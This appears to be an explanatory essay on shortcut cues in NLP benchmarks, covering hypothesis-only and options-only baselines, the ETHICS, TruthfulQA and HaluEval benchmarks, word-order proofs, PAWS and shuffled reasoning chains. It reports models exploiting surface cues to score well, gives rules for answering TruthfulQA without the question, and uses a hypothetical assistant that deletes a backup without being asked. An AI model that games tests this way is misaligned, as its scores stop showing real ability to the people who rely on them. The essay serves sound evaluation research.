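*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a fastText classifier trained on the hypotheses alone. fastText is close to a bag-of-words model, but it also uses bigrams and so keeps a little word order. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on ten datasets with an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in order. The table gives some of the accuracies. "Most common label" is the score of a program that always gives the same answer, and "full input" is the best result each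 paper lists for a model given both premise and hypothesis.

| Dataset | Hypothesis-only model | Hypothesis only (%) | Most common label (%) | Full input (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | fastText | 67.0 | 34.3 | 86.5 |
| SNLI | LSTM | 69.0 | 34.3 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | fastText | 53.9 | 35.4 | 77.0 |
| MultiNLI | LSTM | 55.5 | 35.5 | 80.6 |
| SciTail | LSTM | 66.6 | 60.0 | 77.3 |
| SPR | LSTM | 86.6 | 65.4 | 80.6 |
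| SICK | LSTM | 56.9 | 56.9 | 84.6 |
| DPR | LSTM | 50.0 | 50.0 | 49.5 |

On SNLI and MultiNLI, the LSTM scored only about two percentage points higher than fastText, even though it also had pretrained word vectors. Single words and pairs of adjacent words therefore carried most of the signal in the hypotheses.

The signal came from how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. They received a caption and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To contradict a caption, they often wrote that someone was sleeping, that nobody was there, or that the animal was a cat (many of the photographs showed dogs). To write a sentence that might or might not be true, they added a purpose or a cause. The instructions may have encouraged some of these habits. They included "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a hypothesis that follows from "Two dogs are running through a field", and *animal* and *outdoors*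 were both among the five words most strongly associated with that label.

A full-input score of 86.5% on SNLI is 52 points above always guessing the most common label, but only about 20 above fastText, which can't be doing inference. The best of the three full models that Gururangan and colleagues tested still correctly labelled 72.7% of the items that fastText got wrong, so these scores don't show that the full models ignored the premise.

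On SPR, the LSTM beat the best published full-input result without seeing the premise. Some of its performance may come from knowledge of the world. One hypothesis, for example, is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and judges usually are aware of what they dismiss. Poliak and colleagues accept that such knowledge is part of understanding language, but point out that using it alone is hardly in the spirit of inference.

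A hypothesis-only score at chance does not always show that a task requires the premise. On SICK, models that also saw the premise did far better than the hypothesis-only LSTM, so the premise evidently mattered. On DPR, which tests what a pronoun refers to, the best full-input result was also at chance, so the low baseline shows only that nobody had yet found a way to do the task.

Later datasets had the same problem. *MedNLI Is Not Immune* (2021) reports that a hypothesis-only fastText classifier scored 62.6% on MedNLI, a clinical dataset, where always choosing the most common label would score 33.3%. SNLI and MultiNLI are still used with their cues intact. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* that GPT-4's accuracy on MultiNLI items fell from 85.6% to 54.3% when hypotheses ended with an irrelevant negation such as "and green is not red".

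### Argument comprehension

An argument usually depends on an unstated assumption, called a warrant. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a claim and a reason, and the model has to pick which of two warrants makes the argument work, so random guessing scores 50% on average. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The two warrants are "Other search engines don't redirect to Google" and "All other search engines redirect to Google".

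*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the benchmark, concluded that nobody could solve it just by looking at which words and phrases occur. Each wrong warrant supports the opposite claim, so the researchers added reversed copies of the training items to the data. Their neural models then did no better than guessing, and the paper cited this failure as part of its evidence.

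In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the original items. Its best score was 77%, just below the 79.8% average of people without training. Niven and Kao then removed the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to complete.

| Model | Full item, mean (%) | Full item, best run (%) | Warrants only, mean (%) | Warrants only, best run (%) |
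|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of vectors | 56.4 | 59.5 | 56.7 | 60.6 |
| BERT | 67.1 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 71.2 |

The bag of vectors is an order-blind model that uses a pretrained vector for each word instead of a count. It scored the same with and without the argument, so it used only the warrants. BERT kept most of its score without the argument too. (Its means are low partly because 5 of the 20 full-item runs failed to train.)

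The word *not* was the strongest single cue. In 64% of all items, exactly one of the two warrants contained it, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. In the test set, it was right only 52% of the time, which helps explain why the order-blind baseline scored just six points above chance there. Anyone who had run only that baseline might have considered the benchmark sound. Running BERT on the warrants alone exposed the problem much more clearly, because BERT could combine many weaker cues.

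Niven and Kao balanced the cues by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the other warrant marked correct, so each warrant is right once and wrong once. A model that reads only the warrants has to give the same answer both times, so it gets exactly half right. A linear bag-of-words model also gets exactly half right, even when given the whole item, because only the words in the warrants affect its choice. BERT saw the whole item and wasn't limited in this way, but its mean accuracy fell to 50.4% and its best run to 53.3%.

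The balanced test is stronger evidence than the warrants-only runs, which showed only that cues could have produced most of BERT's score. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension, and they recommend replacing the original version with the balanced one. Their conclusion is about a 2018 model trained on 1,210 arguments, and a newer model could well do better on the balanced items. But a score on the original items is poor evidence of comprehension for any model that trained on them.

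### Moral judgement

ETHICS is a dataset of more than 130,000 examples about everyday morality. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, built it to measure whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. It has five parts:

- Justice: is this a reasonable ground for treating someone differently, or for saying that they deserve something?
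- Deontology: is this a reasonable excuse for refusing a request, or a real duty of someone in this role?
- Virtue: does this character trait fit what the person did?
- Utilitarianism: which of two situations is more pleasant?
- Commonsense: did the narrator do something clearly wrong?

The simplest baseline averaged the pretrained vectors of the words in a text, so it ignored word order. Of the two test sets, the "hard" one contains the items left after adversarial filtering, which removes those that are easiest to predict. The strongest full-input model on average was ALBERT-xxlarge, fine-tuned on the dataset.

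| Part | Chance (%) | Word averaging, ordinary test (%) | Word averaging, hard test (%) | ALBERT, ordinary test (%) | ALBERT, hard test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 59.9 | 38.2 |
| Deontology | 6.3 | 18.2 | 9.7 | 64.1 | 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 | 8.5 | 8.1 | 64.1 | 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 81.9 | 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 | 62.9 | 44.0 | 85.1 | 59.0 |
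| Average | 24.2 | 33.5 | 22.2 | 71.0 | 47.9 |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the ETHICS dataset is too difficult for models that ignore word order. The virtue results support this, since word averaging scored at chance, but the utilitarianism results do not. On utilitarianism, word averaging scored 17.9 points above chance and ALBERT scored 31.9 points above, so more than half of ALBERT's gain was achievable without word order. On commonsense morality, about a third was.

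The low scores on justice and deontology are partly due to the scoring rule. A model gets credit only if it labels every statement in a related group correctly, and with four yes-or-no statements, random guessing succeeds one time in sixteen. If a model's mistakes were independent, a group score of 18.2% would mean that it labelled about 65% of individual statements correctly (0.182^(1/4)). Word averaging may therefore have done about as well on deontology as on commonsense morality. This estimate is rough because the statements in a group share many words, so the mistakes are unlikely to be independent.

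On the hard test, word averaging scored 42.6% on utilitarianism and 44.0% on commonsense morality, well below chance. The filtering had removed so many items with helpful word cues that the cues in the remaining items tended to point to the wrong answer. Reversing the baseline's answers would give 57.4% and 56.0%. A model that ignores word cues has an advantage on these items over one that gives them reasonable weight, so the hard test scores aren't a neutral measure of judgement either.

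Some individual words are legitimate evidence for the right answer. One pair compares eating an apple with eating a Tide pod, a capsule of laundry detergent, and swapping those words changes which experience is worse. Relying on other words would be harder to defend, and the paper doesn't break down the baseline's score by word. The ALBERT results are very old, but the word-averaging scores are still useful as a minimum that newer models should clearly exceed on the same test items.

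*Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) trained classifiers on single words and bigrams from nineteen benchmarks, including sets on moral judgement, causal reasoning and legal reasoning. It found that these simple features can predict benchmark answers.

### TruthfulQA and its answer rules

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) contains 817 questions that people might get wrong because of a common misconception. Its purpose is to measure whether language models repeat such falsehoods. The original task was to write an answer, but many researchers used a multiple-choice version with one right answer and usually four or five wrong ones.

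In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout) showed how to answer much of that version without seeing the question. Turner analysed 256 items and used two rules.

One rule eliminates any answer that would make another answer true as well, since only one option can be correct. Suppose the options are that water cannot be turned into wine, that miracles can do it, that Jesus did it, and that it can be done. If Jesus did it, then it can be done, so the rule eliminates the option about Jesus. It eliminates the option about miracles for the same reason. The other rule picks the odd one out, because many wrong answers were paraphrases of each other.

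| Method | Question shown? | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | no | 22.4 |
| Always choosing the odd one out | no | 73 |
| Both rules, theoretical score | no | 79.6 |
| Both rules, carried out by Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 66.6 |
| GPT-4 at its release | yes | 60 |
| Best published result, November 2024 | yes | 80.8 |

The theoretical score depends on Turner's own judgements of which rule applied, and may be slightly too high because of a labelling mistake. The score with Gemini did not depend on those judgements and was still three times chance. A linear bag-of-words baseline could not have found either rule, because it scores each option separately and both rules depend on comparing options.

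Turner also examined HaluEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model can spot made-up answers. In its question-answering part, labelling every answer longer than 27 characters as made up was right 93.3% of the time, while GPT-3.5, given the full text, was right 62.6% of the time. *Judging by the Cover* confirmed the pattern in 2026, finding that the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. A newer benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from this part of HaluEval and so has the same fault. Turner advises against using HaluEval at all.

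Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), who maintain TruthfulQA, responded quickly with *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. It introduced a version with one right and one wrong answer per question, so a model cannot find the right answer by picking the odd one out. They chose each wrong answer by hand to express the relevant misconception and, where possible, to resemble the right answer in format and length.

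Evans and colleagues doubted that the old scores were badly inflated. If the extra options had been revealing the answer, they argued, capable models should have scored higher on the old version, but nearly all scored higher on the new one. This is weak evidence, because chance accuracy rose from about 22% to 50%, and models would be expected to score higher with two options even if they had partly relied on the old rules. Evans and colleagues still recommend the new version, since future models might exploit the old one.

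The new version has its own cues. *Judging by the Cover* describes a logistic regression on six features of an answer, including its length, how many negations it contains and how much it hedges. Without access to the question, the classifier correctly labelled 68.9% of the answers as true or false, compared with 50% by chance, and its AUROC was 0.715. Negation mattered most, and removing the negation features lowered the AUROC to 0.592. The project's page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

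This cue is partly legitimate, because the right response to a question about a misconception is often "No". But a model that denies every surprising claim would also benefit, whether or not it had learned the facts. A good score on binary TruthfulQA is therefore better evidence that a model avoids repeating popular myths than that it gives truthful answers in general. Researchers can reduce the style cue by using a 476-pair subset from the same project, on which the six features reach an AUROC of only 0.528.

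### Training a model on the options alone

The six-feature classifier can use only the cues that its designers thought of. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used a language model that could learn other cues from the data. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 83% on held-out items from binary TruthfulQA.

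The table's full-input comparison on other benchmarks uses the average accuracies of ten language models. These figures come from *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice questions.

| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Fine-tuned on options only (%) | Average of ten models with the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 78 |
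| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 84 |
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 79 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 63 |

In HellaSwag, a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. GoldenSwag is a subset that other researchers selected to fix HellaSwag's faults, partly by checking whether models could answer when prompted with only the options. Fine-tuning a small model without the beginning of the text made GoldenSwag look worse than HellaSwag. On both, the small model beat the average of much larger models that had the beginning. The comparison isn't quite fair, since only the small model was trained on the benchmark, but it is hard to treat a high score on either as evidence of common sense.

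MMLU, a collection of exam questions, was much harder to answer from the options alone. Its successor MMLU-Pro has ten options instead of four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote many of the extra wrong answers. Chance accuracy fell from 25% to 10%, but the options-only score rose from 39% to 41%. Machine-written wrong answers apparently have a recognisable style. Without fine-tuning, the same small model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, so nearly half of its 41% came from training on the benchmark.

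Such cues don't seem to contribute much to strong models' MMLU-Pro scores. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) combines the options of several questions into one pool. Choosing an option because it is written like a right answer then helps much less, because the pool also contains the right answers to other questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 89.8% in the usual format and 88.6% with pooled options, while Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model, fell from 72.5% to 51.8%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a larger drop, from 88.7% to 81.2%. A larger pool also gives a model more wrong options to choose from, so these drops don't measure only the use of shortcuts.

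### Word cues, knowledge and guessing the question

A language model can pick the right option without seeing the question for at least three reasons. The option's style may mark it as correct, it may be the only true option, or the options together may let the model infer the question. Only in the first case can the model answer without the knowledge that most exams are meant to test.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tried to tell these apart by reading the models' written reasoning. They gave twelve language models 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions), with and without the question text. Given only the options, all twelve did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC right.

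The researchers then classified 180 pieces of reasoning about ARC options, 60 from each of three of the models, covering both right and wrong answers. Some relied on superficial cues, as when one model chose 1.5 from a list because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts, rejected options that were false, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the question and answered it. When a model guessed the question, its guess matched the meaning of the real one for 83% of right answers on ARC and 77% on MMLU, but for only 9% and 13% of wrong answers.

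Written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe how a model reached its answer, so the researchers treat it as soft evidence. They ran three checks on it, including whether it mentioned cues that they had planted in the options. They also can't rule out that a model remembered some questions from its training data, although none of the guesses matched a question word for word.

*BenchMarker* turns this distinction into an automatic test. Three strong models see only the answer options, choose an answer and guess the question. The test counts a shortcut only if the majority answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, the models answered 83% of items correctly without the question, but the test counted only 6% as shortcuts. It found shortcuts in 31% of HellaSwag items and 12% of MMLU items. Its judge agreed with human annotators in 82% of cases.

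The 6% figure is probably too low for TruthfulQA. Its answers often restate the question (for example, "No, water cannot be turned into wine"), so a model can reconstruct the question and still choose the answer because it begins with "No". The six-feature classifier has no factual knowledge and can't reconstruct questions, yet it labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Many more than 6% of the items therefore contain style cues, whether or not strong models need them.

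A legal exam most clearly separates knowledge from surface cues. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, collected 11,990 questions from the exam for appeal-court judges in Ukraine. Each question has four options, so random guessing would get about 25%. Always choosing the longest option got 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words got 30.1%. Searching for the options in Ukrainian legislation did even worse, mostly because the search seldom singled out one option.

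Ovcharov then removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could often answer from the options alone, which left 8,128. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of these right from the options alone, compared with 95.8% on a sample of 400 when it also saw the question text. In one exam item, a child under 14 may perform "minor everyday transactions" according to one option and "various everyday transactions" according to another. Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the first as the law's wording, but word counts offer little help in choosing between them.

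A preference for certain positions can also look like knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% without the question simply because it answered A on 92% of items, and A was right more often than the other letters. To exclude this, Ovcharov moved the right answer to each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores what the options say and picks position j with probability qⱼ, its average accuracy over the four versions is

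(q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄) / 4 = 1/4

however strong its preference is. GPT-5.6 averaged about 50%, so it was using the content.

The exam and its answers have been public since July 2024, so the models might have memorised them. Ovcharov tested this by hiding one wrong option and asking for its exact wording, which nobody could work out from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the wording on 8.6% of the 8,128 items. It scored 49.3% on the same items without seeing the question, but did no better on those whose hidden option it nearly reproduced than on the rest, so memorisation is unlikely to be the main explanation for its score.

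A high options-only score on this benchmark weakens the claim that the exam tests whether a model can apply the law to a particular question, because GPT-5.6 could answer about half of the remaining items without seeing the question. The score doesn't suggest that the model is ignorant of the law. Options-only scores depend heavily on the format of the options. In LEXam, another legal benchmark, the options are combinations such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question and have no legal content of their own. Models scored at chance on it without the question.

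## When the right answer depends on word order

"The user told the assistant to delete the backup" and "The assistant told the user to delete the backup" contain the same nine words. In the first, an AI assistant that deletes the backup is following an instruction, but in the second the deletion was the assistant's idea, which a safety reviewer would want explained. A benchmark that tests whether the user requested the deletion has to give the two sentences opposite labels. A bag-of-words model ignores word order, so it gives both the same label and gets one wrong.

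### The score on reordered pairs

Suppose a test set consists of pairs of texts. The two texts in each pair contain the same words, each the same number of times, but one is positive and the other negative. A model that ignores word order gives both texts the same score and therefore the same answer. That answer is right for one text and wrong for the other, so the model's accuracy is exactly 50%.

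A bag-of-words baseline has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 when each positive text is paired with a negative text that contains the same words in a different order. Both texts in pair i get the same score, sᵢ. AUROC averages over every comparison of a positive text with a negative one, counting 1 if the positive text scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. For any two pairs i and j, comparing the positive text of i with the negative text of j gives sᵢ against sⱼ, and comparing the positive text of j with the negative text of i gives sⱼ against sᵢ. These two comparisons count 1 and 0, or ½ each if the scores are equal, so they average ½. The two texts within a pair always tie, which also counts ½.

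The proof doesn't depend on the weights, the amount of training data or the score being linear. A random forest or a large neural network would do no better if its only input were word counts. The proof does require the same trained model to score both texts in a pair, so cross-validation has to keep each pair in the same fold.

Counting bigrams distinguishes the sentences in the backup example, because only the first contains "user told". But "the report is safe and the backup is corrupted" and "the backup is safe and the report is corrupted" have the same word and bigram counts, so a model that uses both still can't do better than 50% on pairs like these. A model that also counts three-word sequences can distinguish them.

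### How many items can be in such pairs

The proof also limits how many reordered pairs a two-label benchmark can contain if the baseline does well on it. Let q be the share of test items that belong to such pairs, and s the accuracy of an order-blind model. The model gets half of the paired items right and at best all of the others, so

s ≤ (1 − q) + q/2 = 1 − q/2, and therefore q ≤ 2(1 − s)

A bag-of-words baseline gives the same answer to two items that contain the same words in a different order, so if their right answers differ, it gets at most one of them right. If the baseline scores 90%, at most 20% of the items can be in such pairs. At 95% the limit is 10%, and at 60% it is 80%, which rules out very little.

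AUROC gives a looser limit on q. If the two labels are equally common, a fraction q² of positive-negative comparisons are between items that both belong to reordered pairs, and the baseline scores ½ on these on average. The AUROC is therefore at most 1 − q²/2, so q ≤ √(2(1 − AUROC)). With an AUROC of 0.90, up to 45% of the items could be in reordered pairs.

These limits are mainly useful when only a published score is available. Anyone who has the dataset can count the pairs by sorting the words of each item alphabetically and looking for identical lists with different labels. Most benchmarks not designed around word order probably contain very few such pairs.

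A low count doesn't show that word order is unimportant to the task, because the limit covers only items whose reordered partner is also in the benchmark. If the user gives the instruction in every item about a backup, a careful reader still needs to work out who told whom, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a model did.

### PAWS

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a dataset to test sensitivity to word order. Each item is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether they are paraphrases. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" have the same words but different meanings. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) is an older collection of about 400,000 pairs from a question-and-answer website. In only about 1,000 of them do both sentences use the same words the same number of times, and 80% of those are paraphrases, so training on QQP does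 little to teach a model that order matters.

To make new pairs, a program swapped words or phrases of the same type within a sentence, such as two place names or two adjectives. It discarded results that a language model rated much less probable than the original. Most of the resulting pairs were not paraphrases, so the researchers also made paraphrases of the Wikipedia sentences by translating them into German and back. Five people judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four agreed.

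The word model in the comparison turns each sentence into a vector and labels the two sentences paraphrases if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.5. Its features include bigrams, so it uses some information about word order. The decomposable attention model matches words across the two sentences without using word order. The first row of the table uses the share of paraphrases in each whole dataset, which is 31.3% for PAWS-QQP and 44.2% for PAWS-Wiki.

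| Method | QQP (%) | PAWS-QQP, trained on QQP (%) | PAWS-QQP, trained on both (%) | PAWS-Wiki, trained on PAWS-Wiki (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not a paraphrase" | – | 68.7 | 68.7 | 55.8 |
| Word model | 83.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 55.8 |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8 | 33.3 | 67.4 | 57.1 |
| LSTM | 86.3 | 34.8 | 57.6 | 71.1 |
| BERT | 90.5 | 33.5 | 85.0 | 90.4 |

The word model scored 29.0% on PAWS-QQP, close to the 31.3% that a program would get by always answering "paraphrase". We would expect this, since the two sentences in each pair have nearly the same words and so a similarity close to 1. Adding PAWS examples to the training data raised the model's score by only one point.

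The word model's accuracy on PAWS-Wiki was 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase". The area under its precision-recall curve was 41.1%, compared with about 44% for a random ranking, so a better threshold would not have fixed this. After further training on 656,000 automatically labelled pairs, its accuracy was 55.6%.

Some of the gains in the third column are less impressive than they look. Decomposable attention's accuracy rose from 33.3% to 67.4%, but a program that always answers "not a paraphrase" would score 68.7%. The model did learn something, because its area under the precision-recall curve rose from 26.3% to 51.1%, but much of the accuracy gain could have come from answering "not a paraphrase" more often.

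BERT processes words in order, yet after training on QQP alone it did almost as badly on PAWS-QQP as the word model. A model can make little use of word order if its training data doesn't require it. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) found something similar in the internal representations of four language models. The overall similarity between two sentences' representations reflected the sentences' grammar, but not whether they agreed on who acted on whom. Some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, did capture who was acting and who was acted upon.

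### Why a chance-level score cannot certify a benchmark

If a benchmark consists entirely of reordered pairs, its makers know before running an order-blind baseline that it will score exactly 50%. The result confirms only that the word counts match. The baseline would score the same if a coin toss decided the labels in each pair, even though those labels would be meaningless.

PAWS-Wiki has some items that share the same total word counts but have opposite labels. This can happen when a sentence has both a back-translated paraphrase and a word-swapped version with a different meaning. The dataset can pair the back translation with the original, labelled as a paraphrase, and with the swapped version, labelled as a non-paraphrase. The two items' word counts match because the original and the swapped version have the same words, unless an annotator corrected the grammar.

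The way the sentences were made could still reveal the answer. In the Wikipedia data, 88% of the word-swapped pairs were non-paraphrases, while 95% of the back-translated pairs were paraphrases. A model might therefore do well by recognising the slightly odd English of swapped sentences, without comparing their meanings. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by having people correct or reject awkward sentences, but the word model's score can't show whether they removed it.

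This can go badly wrong in benchmarks for matching images with captions, whose makers often created a wrong caption by swapping, replacing or shuffling words in the right one. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, tested two models that never received the image, one that scores how plausible a sentence is and one that scores its grammar. Choosing the caption with the higher score matched or beat the best of 17 image-and-text models on nine of ten tasks. A reader can reject one of the wrong captions, "The grass is eating the horse", without seeing the picture.

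On the swapped and shuffled captions, a bag-of-words model would have scored exactly 50%, even though most of the answers could be worked out from the text alone. Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement using fluent wrong captions written by ChatGPT. They then selected items so that neither the plausibility nor the grammar score favoured the right caption overall. They left out shuffled captions because these are very unlikely to be fluent.

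### Cues that word counts miss

Two words can predict a label through their order alone. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) planted such a cue in datasets of film reviews and online comments by inserting the same two artificial words into some texts and setting the label according to which came first. The words could be up to 50 positions apart, so bigrams would seldom have revealed the pattern.

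The researchers tested LSTM and BERT models on texts in which only planted cues predicted the label. One cue was the order of two words that both appeared in every text, so a bag-of-words model would score at chance on it. Across this cue and two others, models trained on data with the cue averaged more than 99.9% accuracy, while those trained on the original data scored 50%. Accuracy on the ordinary test sets fell by at most 0.6 points on average, so the usual test score would not have revealed that a model had learned the cue.

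The position of the right answer can also reveal it. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot benchmark of 250 pairs of designs, texts and other items, in which a model has to choose the item that experts preferred. Always choosing the first item would score 95.6%, because the preferred item came first in that share of pairs. A rule based on a word in the filenames scored 91.2%. A word model that scores each option separately could use the filename cue if its input included the filenames, but it couldn't use the position cue. Randomly swapping the order within pairs brought the share with the preferred item first close to 50%.

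Formatting can also reveal the label. If a bug in the collection program left the final full stop off every harmful transcript in a benchmark, a baseline that discards punctuation would miss the pattern.

Another cue is word overlap between two parts of an item. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) trained the language model RoBERTa on a few examples from MultiNLI and tested it on HANS, a language inference dataset in which the words of the second sentence also occur in the first. For example, "The president was advised by the doctor" implies "The doctor advised the president", but "The president advised the doctor" does not. RoBERTa was right on 98.7% of the items where the second sentence follows from the first, but on only 7.4% of those where it doesn't. It evidently treated shared words as a sign of entailment.

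A linear score over the pooled word counts of two sentences has no term for the overlap between them. The bag-of-words model in the PAWS experiments could use overlap because it compared two separate vectors, one for each sentence. This helps explain its 83.2% on QQP.

A linear model also misses some combinations of words that have nothing to do with order. Take four invented requests:

- harmful: "disable the firewall", "enable the malware"
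- harmless: "enable the firewall", "disable the malware"

To get all four right, a linear score would have to be positive for both harmful requests and zero or less for both harmless ones. This is impossible because the two harmful requests together contain exactly the same words as the two harmless ones, so the two pairs of scores have the same sum. A penalised logistic regression trained on equal numbers of the four would give every word a weight of zero and have an AUROC of 0.5. A decision tree could solve the task from the same word counts, so the baseline fails here because its score is linear, not because it ignores word order.

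### Misleading failures of partial-input baselines

Partial-input baselines can fail in the same way. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) shows this by planting obvious cues in SNLI, a language inference dataset. The first version copies each item three times, gives each copy a different one of the three possible labels, and replaces its first sentence with the name of that label. A model that reads only the second sentence gets the same text with three different labels, so it can't beat chance, while a model that reads both sentences can copy the answer.

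A baseline that reads only the first sentence would catch this, as would a bag-of-words model that reads both. The second version is harder to catch. Feng and colleagues added one code word to each sentence, and the combination determined the label:

| Code word in the first sentence | B in the second | D in the second | F in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
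| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so a single code word gives no information about the label. If the dataset contains only these nine combinations, a baseline that uses only one of the sentences scores at chance. So does a regularised linear bag-of-words model that uses both, for the same reason as with the firewall and the malware. A model that can combine the two words gets every item right.

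The researchers also looked for a cue of this kind in the original SNLI data. BERT scored 70.1% when given only the second sentence, and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the first. Adding the noun therefore corrected about 15% of the ordinary baseline's errors. In one corrected item, the second sentence was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was *camera*. Several similar training items in which a child smiled at a camera or held one were labeled "contradiction".

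Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a person, and therefore a cue that a normal partial-input baseline would miss. This is convincing for *camera*, but less so for their example that pairs *train* with the second sentence "A boy is playing with toys". A train in the scene is some evidence that the boy has a toy, so part of the 4.5-point gain may reflect reasonable guesses. The artificial datasets alone are enough to prove that a failed baseline rules out only the patterns it could have learned.

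Choosing items for their effect on a baseline can push its score below chance, as with the hard test of the ETHICS dataset. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took language inference items that a partial-input or n-gram model had answered correctly and edited the context so that the right label changed. An n-gram model that used runs of up to four words then scored 16% on the SNLI items, which have three labels, and 24.3% on a second set with two, because the old cues were still there but now pointed to the wrong answer.

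### A language model that reads shuffled text

Some researchers test how much word order matters by giving a language model shuffled text. Unlike a classifier that ignores word order, a language model may answer differently after each shuffle, and it can use patterns learned in training to predict the original sentence. *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) also notes earlier findings that models pretrained on shuffled text can still perform well.

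If the shuffle is completely random, no model can average more than 50% on pairs of texts that have the same words in a different order and opposite labels. For example, shuffling "The user told the assistant to delete the backup" produces the same jumbled texts, with the same probabilities, as shuffling "The assistant told the user to delete the backup". A model can guess the more likely original, but it will be wrong whenever the shuffled text came from the other one.

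On other items, a language model can do much better than a linear baseline because it knows what the words mean and which combinations make sense. Kavumba and colleagues shuffled the words of the answers in COPA, a two-option test of cause and effect, and RoBERTa still scored 78%, which they took as a sign of superficial cues. But in their example, which asks why a host cancelled a party, one shuffled answer still contains *worried*, *catch* and *flu*, and the other contains *certain*, *had* and *flu*. A reader can still guess what the answers meant and reason about them, so the 78% may include some common sense.

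Reconstructing the exact word order is hard for models, though. *Language Re-generation* (Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues, 2026) trained GPT-2 models to restore fully shuffled sentences. The models restored about 23% of sentences exactly when the sentences averaged 12 words, and almost none when they averaged 47, although the output was fluent. These small models had been pretrained on shuffled text instead of ordinary English, so current models would probably do better.

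In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked twelve more recent models to unscramble fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which have only one accepted order. The best score was 31% without step-by-step reasoning and 62% with it. The models often explained the meaning correctly but got the order wrong. A language model may therefore be able to answer a question from shuffled words even if it can't rebuild the sentence.

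### Shuffled reasoning chains

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, shuffled the reasoning that language models write before giving an answer. Three models each solved 30 competition maths problems from AIME 2025 ten times. The researchers then altered each chain of reasoning, gave it back to the same model and made the model immediately complete the phrase "Thus, the answer is", so that it could not solve the problem again.

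| Reasoning given to the model | OLMo-3.1-32B (%) | GPT-OSS-120B (%) | DeepSeek-V3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0 | 90.9 | 89.7 |
| All words shuffled | 77.7 | 62.2 | 89.7 |
| Random words | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3 | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| None | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

Two of the models did about as well with all the words shuffled as with the original chain. The random-word control replaced each word with one drawn according to word frequencies in the reasoning, presumably pooled from many chains, since the frequencies of a single chain would nearly reproduce its bag of words. Accuracy fell almost to zero, so the models needed the particular words of the chain, not just a similar amount of mathematical vocabulary. Shuffling tokens, the word fragments that models process, breaks up the words and was nearly as damaging.

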